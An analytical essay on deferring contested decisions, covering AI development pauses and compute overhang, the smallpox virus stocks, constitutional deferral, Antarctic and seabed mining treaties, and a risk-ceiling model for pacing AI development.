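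Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for developing advanced AI sooner, while there was less spare computing power. He reasoned that this would make the transition slower and give researchers more time to solve safety problems as they appeared. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023).

The size of the jump would depend mainly on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause. Suppose the largest training runs normally use four times as much computing power each year, with a factor of 1.4 coming from better chips for the same money and the rest from larger budgets. After a two-year pause, the first training run could be 16 times as large as the last one before it if companies kept expanding at the normal rate, but only about twice as large if budgets stayed flat. Better algorithms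 would add to both figures.

A pause that covers only training leaves companies free to sell the models they already have, so they would have the money and a reason to keep buying chips. A wider restriction that also cut their sales would leave a smaller overhang, but the public would lose more.

Supporters of the overhang argument sometimes overlook that companies would have reached the 16-fold increase by the same date without the pause. The pause makes progress more abrupt, but it does not make the powerful system arrive sooner. It gives people two years to work on the dangers before anything more powerful exists, though they lose the chance to study the intermediate system, four times as large, that they would have had after one year. Whether the extra time is worth more than that chance depends on how much safety researchers can learn from weaker models, and people who expect them to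 learn little have reason to take the overhang seriously.

Less may accumulate during a pause than the simple calculation suggests. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new algorithm works at scale, and a pause would prevent these. Investors may also put less money into chips if they don't know when companies can use them. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption and found none. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because few earlier technologies relied on an input like computer chips, which other industries will pay to improve during a pause.

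Policy also partly determines the size of the final jump. A regulator can raise the limit in steps, much as the ceiling rises in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, so that companies first train a model twice as large, then one four times as large. The regulator would have to keep enforcing limits after the pause ends, against companies with large stocks of idle chips. So overhang is a strong objection to a pause that stops training, leaves chip purchases alone and ends overnight, but a much weaker objection to a gradual release.

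### The smallpox virus stocks

The longest-running deferral of this kind concerns variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the last known case followed a laboratory accident in Britain in 1978. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia.

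Experts advising WHO began discussing the destruction of these stocks in 1986. In 1990 they agreed on a deadline of the end of 1993. Scientists were to sequence the virus's genome by then so that the information would survive. They published a complete sequence in 1993, but virologists disagreed about whether a sequence could replace the virus itself, and WHO let the deadline pass.

A committee of ten experts then met in Geneva and unanimously backed destruction, as Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member countries vote, agreed that the stocks should be destroyed in June 1999. As that date approached, the United States and Russia wanted to keep the stocks. Former Soviet scientists had described a secret programme to turn smallpox into a weapon, and most people under about 20 had never had the vaccine. In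 1999 the Assembly allowed research on drugs and vaccines to continue until 2002 at the latest.

In May 2002 the World Health Assembly noted that the research would not be finished by the end of the year. *Smallpox eradication* (2002), its resolution, authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the virus without setting a new date for destruction. Countries would propose a date when the research results allowed them to reach a consensus. Destruction now depended on everyone's agreement as well as on the research, and the two countries that held the virus were among those that had to agree.

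In 2006, 46 African countries tried to restore a fixed date by proposing to destroy the smallpox virus by June 2010, to allow time for research then under way to finish (CIDRAP News, 2006). The United States offered only a major review in 2010. In 2007 the Assembly chose the review and postponed its own decision until 2011 (CIDRAP News, *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years*, 2007).

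The review had two parts. A scientific review argued that drug developers might need live virus, but a group of independent experts thought that regulators could approve the drugs without it. Lim (2011), in *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction*, adds that every chapter of the scientific review had an author who worked on the virus with one of the two countries. Lim was writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but these ties are still a conflict of interest.

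At the 2011 Assembly, the United States asked for another five-year delay. Iran, speaking for 22 countries, answered that "enough is enough" and wanted a fixed date. Russia's envoy warned that "destruction is irreversible", according to Texas Tech University's *64th World Health Assembly Gives Smallpox a Temporary Stay of Execution*. The two sides settled on three years. The Assembly repeated that the virus should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete, according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011).

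In 2014 countries again failed to agree on a date, and discussion turned to whether someone could now rebuild the virus from its published sequence. An independent group that WHO convened to examine this question concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. In 2016 the Assembly asked for another review of research needs and scheduled another discussion for 2019.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) considered whether live smallpox virus was still needed for three purposes. Most of WHO's advisers thought it was not needed to develop safer vaccines beyond those already approved for study. They were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. Most thought researchers still needed it for antiviral drugs, particularly a second drug that worked differently from the first. The 2019 Assembly did not set a date for destroying the virus either.

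By 2026 the argument had reversed, and WHO's advisers agreed that the virus should be kept for work on mpox as well as smallpox. The committee's web page, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, describes the 2024 Assembly as having "endorsed" this and lists the next review for 2029 "or sooner as needed". A WHO progress report is milder, stating that member countries noted that the research had been useful and should continue.

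### What changed while the stocks were waiting

In 1986 there was no drug against smallpox, and the vaccines had serious side effects. US regulators approved the first drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. Newer vaccines are easier to tolerate, and Russia has approved one from an even later generation.

In January 2018 scientists reported that they had synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, in a laboratory. Their work made it hard to keep treating the two repositories that store the smallpox virus as its only possible source. WHO forbids anyone to make the live virus from DNA, and forbids laboratories other than the two repositories to hold more than a fifth of its genome, but it relies on national governments to turn these rules into law.

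In 2011, critics of keeping smallpox virus could argue that nobody had substantiated claims of undisclosed stocks. Three years later, staff at a US government facility in Maryland found forgotten vials, six of which contained virus that could still infect. Scientists sequenced the genomes, which included one previously unknown strain, and then destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. The discovery supported the US argument that unknown stocks might exist.

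In 2022, mpox spread around the world. The virus that causes it is related to variola, and health services used smallpox vaccines and drugs against it. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths. Mpox is now one reason for keeping variola. It hardly featured in the original debate, although Tanzania and Ethiopia raised it in 2011.

### Useful research, or a condition without end

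Supporters of retention can point to all these products. If the Assembly had destroyed the stocks in 1993, researchers could not have tested the new drugs and diagnostic kits against the virus they were meant for. Retention was also the reversible choice, which the theory of option value favours if the research is likely to affect the decision.

But much of what the delay produced did not depend on live variola. Manufacturers make smallpox vaccines from vaccinia, a milder relative. US regulators approved tecovirimat based on safety tests in people and experiments on animals infected with related viruses, much as the independent experts had thought possible in 2010. The drug's value against mpox is also uncertain. Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn* describes a large trial in which the drug was safe but did not speed recovery, and a second trial with similar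 results. The benefits of thirty years of smallpox research are therefore a poor measure of the benefits of keeping the virus.

Critics have a good case that "essential research" became a condition that could always be extended. By 2004, the advisers were already discussing the essential research "required in advance of further consideration" of destruction, so even considering destruction had to wait (WHO, 2004). WHO noted that all the live-virus projects the scientific subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing ones. In 2019 the main remaining need was a second drug with a different mechanism. US regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, but in 2024 the advisers recommended developing additional drugs.

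One defence of that last step is that more drugs would be useful, since some mpox patients on long courses of tecovirimat have developed resistant virus. But this does not show that developing them requires live variola, which was the question for the Assembly. The record fits the critics' reading better, even though the research was genuine and some of it was valuable. The people who ran the programme could nearly always find another worthwhile project, and the countries that hoped to end it had to win over the two that held the virus. The Assembly also has no power to enforce destruction.

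The delay carried its own risk, since stored smallpox virus is a danger for as long as it exists. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a campaigning network's comment on the 2024 debate, argues that the repositories can't be free from risk if inspectors keep suggesting improvements. The inspectors' own findings are fairly reassuring, though, as WHO reported nothing that needed immediate correction after visiting the American repository in April and May 2026.

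The stocks are as easy to destroy today as they were in 1993, so the delay kept the choice physically open, but an advance that neither side controlled has made destruction less useful and less final. In 1993, destroying the stocks would have come close to ending the possibility of smallpox. Now that the sequence is public and laboratories can build related viruses, it would remove one source of danger and leave another. The same advance has weakened Russia's objection, because a government that badly needed the virus again might be able to recreate it.

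## Agreements that hold the status quo while a question stays open

The countries that argued over smallpox postponed their decision a few years at a time. Other agreements leave a question open from the start, and some have lasted for decades. Constitutions are a well-studied example. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) examines constitutional clauses that leave a question for later legislators to settle by ordinary law.

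They explain these clauses with two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* are the time and bargaining it takes to reach an agreement. *Error costs* are the losses from a rule that turns out to be wrong. Deferral can lower both. People who disagree about what a rule should be can often agree that there should be one, and the losing side gives up less because it can try again later. Later legislators will also know more, and can usually correct a mistake in an ordinary law more easily than they could amend the constitution. But legislators may inherit more questions than they can handle, or never settle them, which leaves a gap in the constitution.

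Ginsburg and Dixon studied 981 constitutions and found that about 59% left at least one of 120 issues to ordinary law, most often who qualifies for citizenship. Each additional clause leaving an issue to ordinary law was associated with a roughly 5% lower risk that the country would replace its constitution. They controlled for wealth, democracy and ethnic divisions, but the clauses may not be the cause, because politicians who trust one another may both defer more decisions and keep their constitutions longer.

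South Africa's land reform is an example of successful deferral. In the talks before 1994, the National Party wanted to protect existing owners, while an important part of the African National Congress saw redistribution as fundamental to democracy. By 1996 the greater worry was that a badly designed reform would damage food supplies and exports. The new constitution therefore required the state to widen access to land but left the methods to parliament. Governments could then change the programme as they learned which kinds of black-owned farming were viable. Many supporters of land reform disliked the changes, so the case is stronger evidence that deferral kept the policy flexible than that it produced a good policy.

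Iraq is one of the failures. The drafters of its constitution faced deep divisions and a very short timetable, so they left parliament to decide the electoral system and much of how oil revenue would be shared. Parliament passed no basic election law until 2009. It still hadn't passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote, and the Kurdish region had meanwhile passed its own. Ginsburg and Dixon argue that leaving such divisive questions open severely strained a new parliament and raised the stakes of every contest over who would govern.

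Ginsburg and Dixon suggest that drafters who defer a high-stakes question should also write interim rules. Australia's constitution did this for federal elections. Parliament took a year to replace the interim rules on who could vote and 17 years to replace those on voting procedures. The delay did no harm because the interim rules stayed in force until they were replaced. Iraq had no such rules for its oil, so a region could gain by acting first.

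### How the Antarctic Treaty freezes territorial claims

A *standstill clause* is meant to remove that kind of gain by providing that nothing anyone does during the delay will improve their claim. The best-known example is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959.

Seven of the countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty had claimed parts of Antarctica. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists the claimants as Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them, and other countries recognised no claims. Before the treaty, governments tried to strengthen their positions by opening bases, and in 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party that had come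 to build one.

Article IV leaves the competing claims unresolved. A country that joins the treaty neither gives up its claim nor accepts anyone else's. Under the official text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO), nothing done while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim. Countries also may not make new claims or enlarge existing ones during that time.

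An example shows why this removes the reward for acting early. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 20, and each has an even chance of getting it. Building a base costs 3. If only one country builds, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. If both build, the chances are even again. The table shows each country's expected payoff.

| Rule and choice | If the rival stays out | If the rival builds |
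|---|---|---|
| No clause: stay out | 10 | 4 |
| No clause: build | 13 | 7 |
| Standstill clause: stay out | 10 | 10 |
| Standstill clause: build | 7 | 7 |

Without the clause, each country does better by building a base, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up with 7 instead of 10. With the clause, a base no longer affects the outcome, so building one to support a claim wastes 3.

The word "denying" also protects a country that does nothing. In international law, a government can weaken its own claim by staying silent while another occupies disputed land. Under Article IV, Britain can ignore an Argentine station without weakening its claim.

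The clause works only if countries expect others to keep honouring it. In the example, building a base would be worthwhile again if there were more than an even chance that bases would count after all. The treaty also helps to reassure its members by banning military bases and by requiring all stations to be open to inspection at all times (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020), so a suspicious government can send people to look.

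Countries still have reasons to build stations in Antarctica. Some want the science, and a country that joined the treaty later gets a vote at its meetings only if it does substantial research there. A station therefore brings a say in managing the continent, though not title to the land.

The Antarctic Treaty sets no date for settling the territorial claims. This gives no claimant a legal advantage, because each claim stays as it was when the treaty took effect. The lack of a date for destroying the smallpox stocks, by contrast, favoured the two countries that held the virus.

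### From mining rules to a mining ban

The treaty has no rules on mining, and writing some meant returning to the question that Article IV had left open. Somebody has to license a mine and collect the royalties, and a country that claims the land will expect to do both.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty negotiated the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* from 1982 to 1988. The convention noted only a "possibility" that Antarctica had minerals worth exploiting. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it could enter into force only if every country with a territorial claim joined.

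Two of them, Australia and France, refused. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and that August the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in proposing a full environmental regime instead. The law review article *Death of a Treaty* describes how their opposition blocked the convention. For at least 18 months, the dispute also strained the treaty's practice of deciding by consensus (MercoPress, 2021).

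Once most governments had accepted that the convention would not take effect, they negotiated its replacement in less than a year. They adopted the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and it entered into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to minerals except scientific research.

This ban has no expiry date, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains, although many people believe it runs out in 2048. Only the procedure for amending it changes that year. The procedure involves the treaty's *consultative parties*, the 29 countries that currently have a vote.

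- Until 2048, all the consultative parties must agree before anyone can lift the ban.
- From 2048, any one of them can request a conference to review how the Protocol is working.
- The conference can adopt a change to the ban by a majority of the consultative parties, if that majority includes three-quarters of the countries that had a vote in 1991.
- The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including every country that had a vote in 1991.

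Another condition applies both before and after 2048. Under the text reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the mining ban continues unless there is a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. The ban is therefore the default, and a single country from the 1991 group can keep it in place.

Any member can leave the Protocol with two years' notice if a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years. A country that followed the rules could therefore be free of the ban in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if most of the others had already voted to change it.

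In 2016 the consultative parties unanimously reaffirmed the ban in a resolution the United States had proposed. MercoPress (2016) reports that they were partly responding to inaccurate stories about the ban's expiry. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* points out that governments celebrating the ban tend not to mention that it could still come under pressure.

### A promise to make rules for the Moon

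The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from acquiring any part of the Moon by using or occupying it, which is roughly what Article IV does for territory in Antarctica. The treaty is less clear about who may own minerals once they have been dug up. The Moon Agreement, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1979, tried to deal with this by postponing the decision. Its members promise to set up an international regime for mining when it "is about to become feasible".

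Only 18 countries had joined the Moon Agreement by 2023, and Saudi Arabia left soon afterwards. The United States, Russia and China never joined. One reason is that the agreement left less undecided than it seemed to. It declared the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and required members to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries, so countries that hoped to mine the Moon could see that they would lose something by signing.

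Ginsburg and Dixon distinguish clauses that let legislators decide *whether* to regulate from clauses that let them decide only *how*. They expect drafters to leave both questions open when agreement is especially difficult. The Moon Agreement left open only how to regulate, even though countries disagreed about the principle. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty left the whole dispute open, so every claimant could sign it.

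Countries outside the Moon Agreement have since made other arrangements. A 2015 US law allows American citizens to own the space resources they extract. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles under which extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Dozens more countries have signed since. If lunar mining becomes feasible, many of the countries able to do it will already have committed to a different approach.

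### The two-year clock for seabed mining

The deep seabed is also "common heritage", but most countries have joined the treaty that governs it. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to manage minerals outside national waters. The convention entered into force in 1994 and now has 172 members, including the European Union.

The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001. Companies mainly want *polymetallic nodules*, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority's members want to agree on detailed rules, the Mining Code, before it approves commercial mining. The code would cover environmental damage, liability and how countries share the proceeds.

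Countries that wanted to mine could see that opponents might never finish the rules, so a 1994 agreement modifying the convention provided for a deadline. If a member country's company intends to apply to mine, that country can ask the Authority's Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules and principles exist.

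This changes the default. Until someone starts the countdown to the deadline, no mining happens without an agreement, but once the deadline passes, mining may go ahead even if the code is unfinished.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked the clause in the summer of 2021. It sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a code. The subsidiary had not applied to mine, so the Council had no application to approve. Members set a new target of 2025 for the code and declared that no mining should take place without rules, but they did not agree on whether the clause would oblige the Council to approve an application.

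The deadline created pressure but did not produce an agreement, because the disagreements that had delayed the rules remained. The clause has no second deadline. A company can apply at any time, so the members have kept negotiating without being sure what will happen if one does.

### The position in late 2026

No company has yet submitted a mining application to the Authority. The Metals Company planned to submit one in June 2025 but applied to the United States instead.

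The United States never joined the convention, partly because it objected to the seabed provisions. In 1980, during the negotiations, Congress passed a law that let American companies explore and mine the international seabed. Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* explains that Congress expected the country to join the eventual treaty. The law is another temporary arrangement that outlasted the delay it was meant for, and it is still in force 46 years later.

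In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied soon afterwards, and other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* found that, in the main mining region, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, companies had sought or obtained US rights to an area about half as large as the area the Authority has allocated there. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's contracts, and some with one another. The Metals Company's own application overlaps with areas that its Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries are exploring under the Authority's rules, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

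The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, also changed its procedure in January 2026. Companies used to apply for an exploration licence first and a mining permit later, with a separate environmental study each time. They can now apply for both at once, with a single study. Critics objected that the results of exploration should inform the decision on mining. NOAA replied that it could still require a second study in some cases. The old procedure usefully deferred the mining decision until after exploration. Under the new one, NOAA will decide before seeing the results of exploration unless it requires a second study.

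By the end of September, NOAA had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company, meaning that it had accepted the firm's qualifications and plans. Conservation groups sued over the lack of public information, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), by the Center for Biological Diversity, which is one of the groups. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that in November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on certifying its combined application. Certification would lead to an environmental review before any permit. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, an article sympathetic to the industry, reports that a NOAA official has promised the first mining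 permit within 12 months. NOAA has never issued a mining permit, and nobody yet mines the deep seabed commercially.

The Authority's members met again in March and July 2026 but did not finish the code. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported that more than 45 countries now want a moratorium. The Authority is investigating whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries have broken their contracts, and the subsidiaries have taken the Authority to the international Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls this the chamber's first contentious case.

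American action has made some people at the Authority want to hurry. In March its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, announced that she wanted the code finished by the end of the year, though she had earlier expected it to take several years. Emma Wilson, of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, replied that a code would not bring companies back from the American route and called the race futile. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports both views and her count of more than 30 unresolved disagreements. Wilson is probably right about The Metals Company, which has already committed to the American route. A code could still matter to companies that stay with the Authority, but negotiators are more likely to make mistakes if they finish the rules mainly to beat a rival.

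### Why the territorial freeze is more stable

The table compares the four open questions.

| Open question | Does acting early pay? | What happens without agreement | Capable countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns Antarctica | No, under Article IV | Claims stay frozen | None |
| Mining in Antarctica | No, because of the ban | The ban continues | None |
| Mining on the Moon | Possibly | Countries follow their own laws | United States, Russia, China |
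| Mining the deep seabed | Yes | Members dispute what the expired clock requires | United States |

A standstill clause works better for territory than for minerals. A claim to land is valuable mostly because other governments recognise it. If they promise in advance not to recognise claims based on what a country does during the delay, the country gains little by acting. But a tonne of nickel is valuable to anyone who can sell it, even if other governments don't recognise the seller's title. To remove the reward for taking minerals early, a treaty must stop countries from taking them, and it can only bind the countries that join.

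The seabed rules also reward early movers. A company that explores an area under the Authority gets priority when it later applies to mine there. The American law gives priority to whichever of its applicants files first. Both rules make sense because few firms would pay to explore a site that a competitor could then take. But they give companies a reason to claim sites while the main question is still open, which Article IV was written to prevent.

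Other countries can still reduce the reward for acting outside the seabed regime. The Metals Company is looking for existing processing plants overseas and considering new ones in the United States, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Members of the convention could refuse to let plants on their territory process the nodules. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) adds that countries outside the convention still have duties under customary international law to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm before they allow mining. Clouds of sediment from mining will not stay inside the licensed area, so other countries may have grounds to complain. These pressures make acting outside the regime less attractive, but they seem unlikely to stop a government that regards the minerals as a matter of national security.

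The small number of countries able to act in Antarctica probably made an agreement easier to reach, but it mattered more to the agreement's survival that the most active countries, including both superpowers, were members from the beginning. Even fewer countries could reach the Moon in 1979, yet they stayed out of the Moon Agreement. The Authority has far more members than the Antarctic agreement, but a single rich country that hasn't joined can destabilize it.

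Inspection helps when members might cheat in secret. Antarctic stations are easy to visit, so the Antarctic Treaty is much easier to check than most limits on weapons. But better inspection would do little for the seabed regime now, because the United States is acting openly and publishing the applications.

### Did Antarctica hold only because nobody wanted to mine it?

A sceptic could say none of this legal design mattered. Antarctica is remote, dark for much of the year and mostly under thick ice, so countries gave up very little when they banned mining there. No company with a working mine and a buyer has ever tested the ban.

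Good evidence supports this view. The seabed regime also looked stable while mining was unprofitable, but it came under strain as the technology improved and governments began to worry about supplies of critical minerals. The commission that manages fishing in the seas around Antarctica works by consensus, as the treaty's members do, but it oversees a commercial industry, krill fishing. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports that the commission has failed for ten years running to agree on protecting the waters off the Antarctic Peninsula. It promised a network of protected areas in 2009 and has created two.

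However, the fishing and mining disputes differ in what happens without agreement, as well as in the money at stake. If the commission can't agree, boats keep fishing under the existing rules, whereas mining stays banned if the treaty's members can't agree about minerals. The need for consensus therefore blocks new protection at sea but preserves the ban on land, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in outcomes is due to commercial interest.

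The objection is weaker for the territorial claims. Before 1959, countries competed for land in Antarctica and were willing to send armed men there, even though nobody could mine it. Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and still kept the peace further south, where their claims overlap. Low commercial value can't explain why the competition became so much calmer, because it hadn't stopped countries from competing in the first place. Both superpowers wanted to keep the continent demilitarised, which surely helped, but Article IV let rivals accept this without conceding anything.

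Low commercial pressure probably also helped the mining ban by making it easier to agree on. Six years of negotiations over minerals suggest that governments took the prospect of mining seriously, but no established industry stood to lose its business and no country knew that it was giving up a rich deposit. The theory of decision costs would predict this, though the Moon Agreement shows that negotiating early is not enough.

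That advantage may not last. Russia has conducted most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential oil and gas, which Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) puts at 70 billion tons. The estimate is little guide to how much anyone could extract at a profit. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Soft consensus hard stalemates institutional dilemma in Antarctic governance* finds that Russia often opposes new Antarctic restrictions as threats to its future access to resources. If extraction became profitable, the Protocol's slow exit process would give other countries years of warning, but only if the country that wanted to drill followed it.

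## Setting the milestone: dates, conditions and who judges them

Governments set a date for the seabed mining rules and a condition, the end of "essential research", for destroying the smallpox stocks. Neither brought about the decision. A milestone can take three forms, which go wrong in different ways:

- *A fixed date.* The decision or rule takes effect on a known day, however much people have learned by then.
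- *A condition.* It waits until something is true, such as a technology passing a safety test, however long that takes.
- *A condition with a long-stop date.* It waits for the condition, but only until a set day. After that, a rule applies whether or not the condition holds.

### What each design leaves uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a government wants factories to clean up their smoke but doesn't know what the cleaning will cost. It can order a set amount of cleaning, or charge for each tonne of smoke and let the factories clean up as long as that is cheaper than paying the charge. If cleaning turns out to be expensive, the order still produces the planned amount of clean air, but at a higher cost. The charge limits the cost of cleaning each tonne but produces less clean air.

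Each method fixes one outcome and lets the other absorb the uncertainty. Once people know the true costs, they will almost always find that neither was quite right, so the government should choose the one whose mistakes do less damage. In Weitzman's formula, the advantage of the charge over the order is roughly

σ² × (*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

where σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the cost of an extra unit of cleaning, *c* is how quickly that cost rises as factories clean more, and *b* is how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls. The charge is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the order is better if *b* is larger. For example, a rescue operation may need a certain number of aircraft. Offering to pay for flights might bring too few, which would be a disaster, so Weitzman thinks it is better simply to order them.

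Deferring a decision to a fixed date settles how long people wait but leaves uncertain how much danger remains when the wait ends. Deferring it until a condition is met does the opposite. So a condition is better if going ahead too early would be catastrophic, and a date is better if a long wait would be.

Weitzman's ideal instruction would be a complete schedule of what to do in every situation. He sets it aside as too complicated, partly because the producer is often the only one who knows which situation has arisen. A condition with a long-stop date is a very simple schedule of this kind.

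In the deployment example, suppose that finding out how the technology turns out takes one, three or ten years, with equal probability. Each year of waiting after the first costs 1, in researchers' wages and upkeep of idle plant. If the government reaches the milestone without an answer, it deploys anyway, because the gamble is still worth 1.2.

| Milestone | Answer takes 1 year | Answer takes 3 years | Answer takes 10 years | Average |
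|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date: after 1 year | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Date: after 3 years | 4 | 4 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Condition: when the answer is known | 6 | 4 | −3 | 2.3 |
| Condition, with a long-stop date after 3 years | 6 | 4 | −0.8 | 3.1 |

The long-stop date does best because the government can act on an early answer and avoid the ten-year wait. But this depends on what the government does when the date arrives. If a bad outcome meant a loss of 30 instead of 12, the gamble would be worth −6, and the government should then refuse the technology instead of deploying it. Drafters therefore have to choose the default together with the date. Under the seabed clause, a missed deadline pushes the Authority towards approving mines, the irreversible step.

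### A proposal to pace AI development

Some proposals for slowing down AI now put numbers on these choices. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

- *A pause.* Companies stop improving their most advanced models, for example by spending all their computing power on serving customers.
- *Minimum shares.* Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the results of that research.
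- *Older models for research.* Companies may use an AI model to help with AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- *A cap on risk.* Independent assessors estimate the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government requires companies to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the simplest option, but thinks the best one would be a well-run cap on risk, which would let companies advance quickly when that was safe and make them slow down when it wasn't. That condition might take a long time to meet. The group estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so it thinks the United States could delay on its own for about that long.

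The proposal therefore limits both danger and waiting. Whether a government can keep to both limits depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody knows. The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

### Gan's model

In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. The danger at any moment is the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur:

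hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

- *h* is the state risk of running the current model.
- *k* × speed is the step risk of moving to a stronger model, so it is higher in months when the company advances faster.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time it grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves.

The government sets a ceiling on the hazard and a deadline, meaning a limit on how late the company may reach any level of capability compared with full speed. Gan's numerical scenario covers the period from AI that can do all programming to AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. The arithmetic goes as follows:

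1. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That would leave about a 6% chance of getting through a single month, and it is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492.
2. Safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job therefore takes about 17 months.
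4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so 30 months are available.

The government can therefore hope to keep both promises. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same work would take about 34 months and no plan could keep both. Research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed for both to be possible.

Any plan needs at least this much, because a company that spends everything on safety never develops the final model. Gan proposes a plan called *learn-then-replay*, in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, the company can then repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises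 under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

At the 69% level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed under the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss comes early because they receive no services until month 30.

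Better evidence on how productive safety research is would reduce the loss of services. A government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with only 7.5 months of initial safety research, which would sacrifice 4.1% of five-year services and also leave a risk of about 8%. Measuring what safety research achieves could therefore be more useful than making the rule more precise.

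### Fixing the danger or fixing the delay

Gan uses Weitzman's distinction to compare a risk ceiling with rules that fix how companies use their computing power. In the scenario, the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of computing power can hold the delay at 12 months in every case, but the risk then varies with how productive the research is.

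A government can keep to its timetable and still make people less safe. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the extra time adds state risk. A rule that lets companies use only older models for research raises it by about 17 points, because it slows development most towards the end, when the models are most dangerous.

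The starting date of a pause also matters. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. In the basic scenario, a pause for safety research helps most at the start, when waiting is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A later pause can be better if stronger models make research more productive and early lessons stop applying. In one version, where research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for a year-long pause is about nine months in.

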